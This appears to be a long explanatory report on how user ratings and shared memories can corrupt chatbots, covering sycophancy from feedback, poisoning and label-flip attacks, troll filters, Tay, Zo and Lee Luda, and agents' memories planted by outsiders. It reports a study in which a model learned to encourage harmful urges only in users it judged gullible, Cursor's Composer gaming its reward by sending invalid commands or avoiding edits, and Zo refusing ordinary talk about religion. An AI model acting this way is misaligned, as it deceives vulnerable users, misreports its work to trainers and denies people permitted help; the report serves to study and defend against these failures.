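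Users pressed a button when they liked an answer, and their ratings helped to produce a GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw in four days. No check for fake accounts or organised groups could have prevented this, because the ratings were honest and uncoordinated. It is unclear how much they contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, reports that company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Some of the problem may predate the April update.

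In a cleaner test run by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users gave to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to receiving hearts, and let the public use all three. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none. Its tone became more cheerful, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. People often leave a heart when a chat is ending, so answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of answers with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

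Users put hearts on only about one answer in a thousand, but training on those hearts changed the chatbot's manner for everyone. The 28% gain was small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers.

A model trained on users' ratings could learn to give harmful advice only to vulnerable users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into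 the simulated users' descriptions, so the experiment shows that such targeting is possible but not how common it would be among real people.

Newer evidence suggests that ratings more often strengthen a tendency than create it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Preference tuning raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it was already present before preference tuning, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people preferred slightly more validating answers on average. But ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

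Neither study examined a chatbot retrained on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account. The formula is also consistent with both findings, because rewarding flattery more highly changes little in a model that almost never flatters but can greatly change one that flatters half the time. A developer should therefore measure sycophancy both before and after adding user ratings.

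### Keeping user ratings below other signals

The most direct remedy is to give user ratings less weight than other measures of quality. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues considered 0.1 a healthy balance and saw no repeated goodbyes at that level. They also suggested counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, which would stop a model from sacrificing helpfulness to get more hearts.

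A low weight on the user signal limits general flattery better than it limits a narrow attack. The other reward models have plenty of evidence about whether an answer is rude or useless, but perhaps none about wags. If they score true and false statements about wags equally, even a small user signal decides between them. Meta kept hostile examples in its heart data because filtering had brought little improvement, and relied on the safety reward to counter them. That is reasonable for dangerous requests, but a safety model may not penalize a false stock market report.

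Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific correction for sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than in the old model, so the rest of the model's behaviour changes as little as possible. However, the developer needs a way to recognise false beliefs, which is easy when the question is about arithmetic but hard when it is about a quarrel between friends.

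### Limiting what one user can contribute

A cap on each account's ratings would stop one enthusiast from supplying hundreds of training examples. It is especially useful where honest ratings are rare. If ordinary users heart one answer in a thousand, an account that hearts every answer has as much influence as 1,000 equally active ordinary accounts.

The cap is weak on its own. If each account can contribute five ratings to a training round, an attacker needs 20 accounts to submit 100 malicious ratings. Those accounts would cost $60 at $3 per prepaid phone number, the price researchers used for Community Notes. An operator should also limit how many ratings on nearly the same question enter the training set, whoever sent them, because the number of bad examples can matter more than their share. The limit should apply to the subject and not the exact wording, because attackers can vary their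 requests without making the attack less effective. When Hillel and colleagues mixed several wordings, the attack worked slightly better in open-ended answers and about equally well in multiple-choice questions.

An operator can give more weight to careful raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and trusting those who usually prefer the better model's answer. This known-answer check works for anonymous users and should catch careless people, but an attacker can pass it by rating honestly on every subject except one. Tracking individuals also reduces their privacy. *BA-DPO* (2026), which corrects for each rater's biases, recommends treating the identifiers and estimated biases as personal data.

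The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* depends on the same person writing the prompt and rating the answer. An operator could separate these roles by having randomly chosen users rate answers to other people's questions, as X does with some of its notes. The attacker would then be unlikely to see the planted answer again, and most strangers would reject it. But companies can't show private conversations to strangers, so this would work only for questions that users agree to share.

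Another defence for DPO data doesn't depend on who sent a rating. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses the winner and loser in up to K pairs. For the simple type of model it analyses, the operator can calculate how much each reversal would affect training without knowing which pairs were reversed. The defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect. Suppose ten pairs out of 1,000 could each shift training by 5 units and the rest by 1 unit each. Ten reversals could then shift training by up to 50 units without the defence, but only 10 with it.

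With this method, the operator has to guess K and discards the ten most informative pairs even if nobody has attacked. A milder version gives such pairs less weight instead of removing them. Neither version would necessarily stop the insecure code, because the calculation may show almost no difference between two programs that differ in a single setting, so the pair would stay in the data.

### The price of making honesty pay

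People who rate answers honestly may lose out to people who exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ordinary preference tuning implicitly combines ratings using something like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for each rival it beats. Under that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study whether a training method can be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can ever gain by misreporting. They prove that existing methods are not, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can ruin the result for everyone else.

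Their proof includes an example with two raters, illustrated here with answers that vary in humour and accuracy. Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system learns to give A. Ana then pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humour. Her reported value for A drops to 0, so the total for A falls to 0.5 and the system learns to give B. Ana gains 0.25, while Ben's value falls from 0.5 to 0.

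A training method that never rewards raters for lying can produce a much worse model. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method, called strategyproof, must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either way, with k raters, people may get no more than 1/k of the total benefit that the best model would give them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that lets raters gain very little by lying. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for every quality, and picks the model that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. Ana can no longer win by exaggerating, as in the median vote on room temperature. The guarantee assumes that values add up in a simple way and that the model can adjust each quality independently of the others, which is unlikely for humour and accuracy in a real chatbot.

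The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Part of its possible error grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers each has judged. To keep that part constant, an operator who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many ratings from each. A panel of 50 people who each judge thousands of answers might provide enough data, but millions of users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down a few times a year would not. The operator also needs to verify the panelists' identities, because anyone who controls 26 of the 50 places controls every median.

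## Removing malicious contributors' data before training

A company can verify the identities of a panel of 50 raters, but not of millions of users. It can instead look for malicious contributors in the data it has collected and remove what they sent before training. Meta's work in 2022 and 2023 on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot now long out of date, is a rare public test of this approach because the company released the conversations and ratings along with its results.

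### What the public sent

Adults in the United States could give any of BlenderBot 3's answers a thumbs up or down, and could pick a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Meta later trained on this data in large batches. Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 conversations from the launch on 5 August 2022 to 17 November.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier, software that detects abusive text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. This was true of 26% of conversations, but the share depends heavily on the threshold. In a conversation of average length, 23 messages, one flagged message is 4.3% of the total, which is below the 5% threshold but above 2%. The adversarial share rose to 42% at a threshold of 2% and to 47% at 1%.

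Paid workers then judged samples of the messages, three workers to each.

| Share that paid workers judged good | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People's own messages | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot answers without a rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Chatbot answers that users liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Chatbot answers that users marked "off topic" | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Chatbot answers that users marked "inappropriate" | 44.0% | 50.0% |

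In adversarial conversations, 23% of people's messages were inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in other conversations. But their ratings were almost as informative as other people's. When they marked an answer "off topic", paid workers usually agreed that it was bad. Much of their feedback was therefore sincere, and someone who insults a chatbot may still report honestly that it ignored the question. Discarding everything from such conversations loses useful ratings, so it is better to filter messages and ratings separately.

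The table also shows that disagreement is weak evidence of malice. Even in standard conversations, paid workers approved of nearly 40% of the answers that users had marked "off topic".

The mix of users changed with publicity. Meta saw far fewer adversarial conversations in a small advertising trial before the launch than after it, when many people wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Facebook and its chief executive. An operator who adjusts a filter during a small trial may face quite different users in the first week of a public release.

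### How the filters work

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare filters. The task is to train a classifier on users' labels to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. The researchers started with messages that paid workers had already labelled, so they knew the right answers. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and made some of the users "trolls", who gave false labels.

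The filters use a model trained on other data to predict what each label should be:

1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the rest, and use it to predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat this for every part.
3. Compare the predictions with the labels that users gave.
4. Remove suspicious data and train the final model on what remains.

A per-message filter removes each message whose label differs from the predicted label. A per-user filter removes all of a person's messages if too large a share of their labels differ from the predictions. A combined filter removes all messages from the worst users, then removes only the mismatched messages from everyone else.

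Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message a score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the weight of f relative to g. The filter removes messages that score below a chosen threshold.

Suppose a user labels five messages, and the model gives those labels probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. An example filter would keep the last message, because its label is probably right according to the model. A filter that also considers the user's other labels could remove it. The probabilities of those four labels average 0.2, so with α = 0.5 the message scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5. If they had averaged 0.9, the same message would have scored 0.75 and stayed in. The user's other labels can also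 keep in a message whose own label has a low probability. If that probability is f = 0.3 and the average for the other labels is g = 0.9, the message scores 0.6.

### What filtering achieved

The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages. In the middle column, half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. In the last column, half the users submitted only disguised abuse, with no obvious insults, and marked all of it safe.

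| Method | No trolls | Half reverse most labels | Half send disguised abuse marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Example filter | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| User filter | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined filter | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against users who reversed their labels, the combined filter removed most of the damage. It did better than the user filter alone partly because these users still labelled one message in five correctly, and removing a user entirely discards those correct labels too. The combined filter caught 83% of the bad data, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. Losing that much good data is a bigger problem for a small service than for one with plenty of data.

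The experiment was small, with only 200 training messages from about 20 users in each run, and its simulated trolls were unsophisticated. Few services would have a user base that was half malicious. Ju and colleagues also tested the soft score on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3, using predictions from an existing safety classifier. The score identified bad messages more accurately than a filter that judged each message alone, so a user's record is useful evidence outside the simulation too.

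### Why disguised abuse defeated the filters

Ju and colleagues call the users in the last column gaslight trolls. Five of the six methods they tested made the classifier worse than using no filter. The sixth, which blends the model's own predictions into the labels instead of removing data, made no difference.

The likely reason is that the filters learned from the data they were supposed to check. Nobody in the training set had labelled disguised abuse correctly, so the model learned from the trolls that such messages were safe, and its predictions matched their labels. Honest users who marked abuse as unsafe could then appear to be wrong. Only 29% of the data the example filter removed came from trolls. The Technion students exploited a similar weakness in Waze by teaching it a false normal speed before staging their traffic jam.

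The user filter removed 63% of the trolls' data and nothing from anyone else, yet the model trained on what remained had the highest error rate of all. Ju and colleagues partly explain this by saying that the disguised wording and one-sided labels made the task harder. An operator therefore can't judge a filter by how many trolls it catches, and has to test the finished model on labels that contributors did not supply.

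For coordinated manipulation, this failure matters more than the success against ordinary trolls. A group that wants to plant a false claim will probably choose a subject that few other people rate, like the invented animal in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment. A filter trained on users' ratings then has no honest ratings to compare with the group's.

### Filtering or paid labels

Xu and colleagues applied a user filter when they trained the improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained reward models on about 94,000 public ratings, about 23,000 labels from paid workers, or both.

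| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on good and bad messages | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Public ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid labels and filtered public ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Filtering added 1.3 percentage points, while switching to paid labels added 8.1. Adding the filtered public ratings to the paid labels gained only 0.4 points and made the model worse at recognising unsafe messages. A reward model trained on just 1,931 paid labels reached 82.5%, more than one trained on roughly 80,000 public ratings.

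The comparison favours paid labels because the test for good and bad messages used only messages on which three paid workers had agreed. A model trained on such workers' labels would predict their judgements better than one trained on the public's. But the gap is large, and models trained on paid labels also did much better on a separate set of safety tests.

The results for the chatbot itself are more mixed. Xu and colleagues tested a smaller version, using a reward model trained on paid labels, public ratings and safety data to classify its answers as good or bad. Training the chatbot to imitate everything the public had written lowered the share classified as good from 82.9% to 79.0%. The share rose to 89.5% when they used a reward model trained only on unfiltered public ratings to select which of the chatbot's past answers to encourage or discourage, and to 90.4% when they used the scoring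 model for this instead. Unfiltered public ratings therefore produced most of the improvement, probably because they were mostly sincere and the reward model averaged out many of the mistakes.

Paid labels helped more than filtering did, but the BlenderBot data were not a hard test for a filter, because many users were rude but few seem to have been trying to teach the chatbot something false. For the full-size chatbot, the researchers also dropped approved answers from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. They did not report a full-size version without this step, so its effect is unknown. The comparison in which paid workers preferred the new chatbot also used only conversations that a classifier had judged safe.

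The public supplied realistic conversations, which paid workers could not. Meta retrained its safety classifier on BlenderBot 3 conversations labelled by paid workers, and its score for catching unsafe messages in such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old score was low partly because the old classifier had already screened the live chatbot's answers, so the unsafe ones that remained were those it had missed. Other operators can likewise take questions from the public and judgements from people they have reason to trust.

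### Estimating who is reliable

Paid labels are expensive, so researchers have kept looking for ways to find bad contributors without them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on public chatbot conversations but drops users with fewer than three conversations, as well as those with more than 100, because the heaviest users are often programs. A language model then picks out the users who give meaningful feedback. This filtering costs little, but an attacker can easily keep each account between the two limits and write plausible comments.

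A more ambitious approach estimates people's reliability and the quality of the answers at the same time. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker a reliability β between −1 and 1:

P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, a perfectly reliable worker (β = 1) picks A 88% of the time. Someone who clicks at random (β = 0) picks A half the time, and someone who reverses every judgement (β = −1) picks A 12% of the time. The software starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating each worker's β. It doesn't need to test workers on questions with known answers.

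One study tested methods that estimate each worker's reliability, using 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older. When simulated bad workers were added until they made up 44% of the total, these methods held up much better than methods that trusted everyone equally. On the original data they barely helped, putting 79.21% of pairs in the right order instead of 79.01%. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar idea while training a language model, giving less weight to labels that are probably wrong.

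A negative β lets the software learn from hostile workers by reversing their answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) examines the danger of this. The formula would fit the data equally well if every reward and every worker's reliability were reversed, so the answers alone can't establish which side is honest. The software follows the majority. In simulations, it chose the right side about 99% of the time when reliable workers outnumbered hostile ones. An attacker with enough Sybil accounts could make it reverse honest workers' answers.

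These methods work best against people who consistently behave badly. In a *BayesJudge* (2026) test, the software easily isolated a simulated rater who always gave the same answer. But as with known-answer checks, someone who lies about only one subject will look reliable, and their lies will count nearly in full. Filters that examine the content instead of the rater can also miss poisoned data. In the *DPOison-VL* experiments, three filters did poorly at separating altered training images from clean ones.

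Yang and colleagues' defence removes the most influential comparisons, regardless of who sent them. They found that it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on those comparisons.

An operator who checks only how accurately a reward model chooses the better of two answers may not notice that a filter has failed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal fell by half once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the models' accuracy hardly changed.

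### The risk to honest minorities

Any filter that looks for disagreement can remove people who disagree honestly. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answers, and 40% of the answers contain a kind of joke that 90 raters find harmless and ten find insulting. The ten agree with everyone else on the remaining answers. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than 30% of answers will remove all ten, and the next version of the chatbot will learn from ratings in which nobody objects to the jokes. Reversing the votes of people with low reliability would be worse, because each complaint about a joke could count as approval.

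Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answered carelessly or dishonestly. In one, 19 of the 123 people who judged whether language was harmful were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues then applied three common filters that use only people's answers.

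The filters worked best when they removed only the worst 2–4% of raters. In the second dataset, a survey of 207 online workers, they were never more accurate than assuming everyone was honest. When they removed more than about 5% of raters, the remaining answers moved away from the true average of honest people. Most spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, while honest people varied more. A filter that treats unusually varied answers as spam is therefore likely to remove honest people.

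Honest disagreement can be hard to recognise, but *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, found a useful sign of it. Annotators had highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. Those who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for those who chose the same label. They had apparently read the post with equal care but disagreed about what counts as hateful.

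Stricter filtering may also be justified. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings are answers people make up on the spot, not real opinions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had no settled view, removing them improved the data. But a filter that changes so many verdicts also affects what the chatbot will treat as harmful, so the operator should review it as carefully as any other policy.

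*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method designed to remove spam while keeping minority views. It estimates a separate correct answer for each group of annotators, such as an age group, and checks each annotator against their own group. In simulations with a 20% minority, its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumed one correct answer for everyone. As the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by about four percentage points.

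The operator has to know which group each person belongs to, or infer it from their answers. Inference can be manipulated, because a hundred fake accounts that consistently agree with each other look like a minority with a shared opinion, and the method would then protect their answers.

An operator often can't tell a sincere minority from a coordinated group by their ratings alone. Fleisig and colleagues recommend test questions with clear answers and records of how long people spent on each task. Account records can also help, for instance if all the dissenters registered on the same afternoon. Before deleting any data, the operator can check what the flagged users disagree with others about. Users who get everything wrong, including simple arithmetic, are probably careless or hostile. If they disagree about only one subject, someone should read what they wrote before deciding whether to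 delete it.

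## Deciding when an update goes live: why chatbots stopped learning online

No filter catches every bad contribution, so operators also have to decide how long to hold new data before it changes what other people see, and what staff should check in the meantime. Microsoft advertised Tay as learning while it chatted, but the makers of today's best-known chatbots mostly train on conversations in batches and release the result as a new version.

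### Four release designs

| Design | What a manipulator can change | Soonest effect on other people | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The model that everyone uses | Minutes or hours | Automatic filters on incoming data |
| Batch retraining with tests | The model that everyone uses | The next release, from hours to months away | Screening, tests, a limited first release |
| Frozen weights, memory private to each user | Mostly the manipulator's own answers | Usually never | Checks on what the software saves |
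| Frozen weights, shared memory or live posts in the context | Answers to anyone whose question matches | Seconds | Approval of entries, filters on replies |

A delay before updates go live limits how often a manipulator can experiment. Someone who sees the effect of each attempt after two hours can try twelve versions in a day. If the operator releases a new model every three months, the same person gets four attempts a year and can't easily tell which one worked. If the system has a shared memory, they can reword an entry every minute until the system repeats it.

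In the table, both the safest design and the one that can be manipulated fastest use frozen weights. Even the safest design is vulnerable, because many assistants now read web pages and email for their users and save notes on what they find. An outsider can get text into the memory an assistant keeps for someone else by publishing a page that the assistant visits.

### Zo's forbidden subjects

Entrepreneur reported that because of what happened with Tay, Microsoft kept the bot's successor, Zo, on the messaging app Kik, where its replies were less public than tweets. Microsoft later offered Zo on other services, including Twitter. eWEEK's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* describes a more cautious bot that declined to discuss politics because people could say awful things about it.

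A reporter chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year for Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added that she was bullied for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed her mention of a song played at her bar mitzvah, but chatted normally about going to church. If she persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo ended the conversation.

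These filters checked for certain words and ignored the rest of the message. They mainly burdened Jewish and Muslim users, who use in everyday life the same words that trolls had used against them. The filters also missed some of what Microsoft wanted to block. In 2017 BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", according to Entrepreneur.

Microsoft kept learning from users after Tay. A spokesperson told Quartz that Zo learned from its conversations, which numbered more than 100 million, and that the team released new abilities methodically. The statement does not make clear whether staff reviewed everything Zo learned before it took effect.

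Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, controlled what its bots learned instead of banning subjects. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that a bot could remember details within one person's conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it would retain for everyone. She said 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku and failed. Kunze had a commercial interest in making these claims, but the approval rule would stop the kind of lasting, shared learning that people feared in Tay. The rule also requires enough supervisors to review what might be retained.

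In November 2018 Microsoft (2018) announced ten guidelines for bot developers. Lili Cheng, the vice president who introduced them, recommended limiting a bot to its purpose, so that one built to take pizza orders avoids race, gender, religion and politics. She also pointed developers to Microsoft's classifiers for offensive text and to tools for tracing the cause of errors. Microsoft's training page *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* advises filtering both the user's messages and the bot's. Cheng's announcement contains no advice on when a bot should learn from its users, although tracing would help a developer find which user had taught the bot something.

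### Lee Luda failed without learning from its users

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is good evidence that delaying updates is not enough. The startup Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports that it attracted more than 750,000 users and went offline after about three weeks. It had told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, and people had shared ways of drawing it into sexual conversations.

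Journalists compared Luda with Tay. Scatter Lab's chief executive rejected the comparison because Luda would not immediately learn from users' conversations, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). The company planned to train the bot on the hostile messages later, with signals to teach it what was acceptable.

The fault came from older user input. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, which summarises the findings of South Korea's privacy regulator, Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps. Luda replied by picking a message from a store of 100 million written by women in their twenties. The remark about lesbians may therefore have been something a real person once wrote to a friend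 or partner, which Luda repeated in reply to a stranger's question.

The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) in April 2021. It found that a clause about "new service development" did not adequately warn people that the company would use their messages to build a chatbot. Users also sued, and a Seoul court issued a judgment in June 2025, which Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists as under appeal.

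Scatter Lab had run a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and banned words it found in their conversations. In an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Kim and Chea, 2021), the chief executive admitted that this was not enough once 820,000 people were talking to the bot. For the next version, the company deleted its old databases, trained the bot to compose new sentences, and had three people judge whether each training example was discriminatory.

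### What happens to conversations now

Meta's BlenderBot 3 also embarrassed its maker in August 2022. Meyer (2022) collected the bot's opinions of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative", depending on who asked. According to Xu and colleagues, Meta kept the bot online and collected more than 353,000 conversations that people had agreed to share, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback, to use in later training.

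The largest chatbot companies now routinely collect conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but on business customers' data only if they opt in. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company trains on the consumer chats of people who allow it, and may also use conversations flagged for safety review. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that the company trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Human reviewers trained by Google read some of these chats and write better answers to users' questions for the model to learn from, so these corrections do not come from the users themselves.

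Rating an answer can override a user's general privacy settings, which people who care about privacy could easily miss. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down even if the user has opted out. Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats when someone sends feedback, even with Keep Activity off. Anthropic stores the whole conversation around a rating for up to five years and may train on it. Ratings also let a manipulator submit a chosen conversation for training with one click, although the company may not select it.

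Anthropic separates ratings from the user's ID before using them, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This protects users from prying employees, but it can make manipulation harder to detect. A company can limit how many ratings each account contributes only if it applies the limit before removing the ID or replaces each account's ID with a consistent code. Without such a code, staff who find one planted conversation can't look up what else the same person sent.

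### Whether Tay caused the change

VentureBeat called Tay a turning point in Microsoft's approach to chatbots. There is good evidence that Microsoft at least became more cautious. It put Zo on a quieter platform, banned the subjects that trolls had used, and talked about protecting the bot from exploitation. Other companies also had to distinguish their chatbots from Tay, as Scatter Lab's chief executive did five years later.

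The case that Tay stopped the industry from updating models continuously is much weaker. Nobody has established that Tay's model learned from Twitter users while it was live. Zo kept learning from conversations in some form. Cheng credited the 2018 guidelines partly to experience with Zo and Microsoft's assistant Cortana, and did not mention Tay.

Large language models also had a batch schedule from the start, because developers train them on huge collections of text before releasing them to users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes this sequence and lists users' data as one of three sources, alongside public web pages and material from partners. The phrase "stopped learning online" is misleading for these models because they had never learned online.

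Companies have practical reasons to update chatbots on a schedule. They can test a fixed version and release that same version to the public, while a model that changes every minute may be different by the time the test ends. New training can also damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so a chatbot that learns this week's slang may get worse at arithmetic. Each update takes computing time, and the new weights have to be copied to every machine that serves the model. One conversation also provides very little evidence of how a model should change. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor's engineers found training on users' reactions to code so noisy that it needed large batches to make progress.

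Privacy law matters too, but it explains the consent forms better than the delay in updates. Scatter Lab used its messages in batches and still broke the law. A delay makes some privacy promises easier to keep. In Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which introduced the choice about training in 2025, the company promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. If a model learned from each message immediately, people would have no time to delete a message before it was used.

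The companies have given only some of these reasons. Microsoft talked about abuse, and Scatter Lab about teaching its bot right from wrong. Cursor's engineers say they test each version because it could be worse than the last in unexpected ways. OpenAI cites privacy law as a basis for how it handles personal data, and Anthropic says it wants conversations to improve its models' skills and safeguards. In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions manipulation or Tay as a reason to train in batches.

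Tay probably made companies more careful about what a bot could say in public, and gave them a well-known argument against letting strangers teach it directly. But chatbots like ChatGPT would almost certainly have been updated in batches even without Tay. If fear of another Tay were the main obstacle to fast learning, companies would probably avoid it everywhere, and they have not.

### Fast retraining in coding tools

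Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe retraining it based on which suggestions people accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. They write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a named model every few months.

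In a simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is higher than that. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

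Cursor's volume of requests protects common suggestions from manipulation better than rare ones. The model handles about 33 million requests in two hours. Suppose 100 colluding programmers each make 1,000 requests in that time and accept every suggestion to use a certain software library. They would supply only 0.3% of all requests, but if just 50,000 honest requests involve that library, the colluders would supply two thirds of the evidence about it. They can reward only suggestions that the model already makes, so the attack would be slow for an obscure library.

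Cursor has described a problem with its rewards that arose without anyone manipulating the system. When training Composer, its larger coding model, the company at first threw out examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to avoid the penalty for failure by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Anyone who filters training data can create the same loophole, since the model receives no penalty for examples the filter discards.

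In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop while monitoring the live service and changed the reward.

SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, had bought Cursor by July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor", which does not establish that Grok learned from programmers' reactions. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, says that Elon Musk confirmed weekly upgrades to an earlier Grok in March 2026 and asked users for feedback. Weekly upgrades would still be batch updates, and the post is a weak source for how xAI used the feedback. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft announced updates to what it calls continuous improvement for AI agents,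 according to Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026). The term can cover anything from rewriting an agent's instructions to retraining its model, which carry very different risks.

### Memories that outsiders plant

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, increasingly keep notes from one task to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark published in November, describes this with two equations:

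Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

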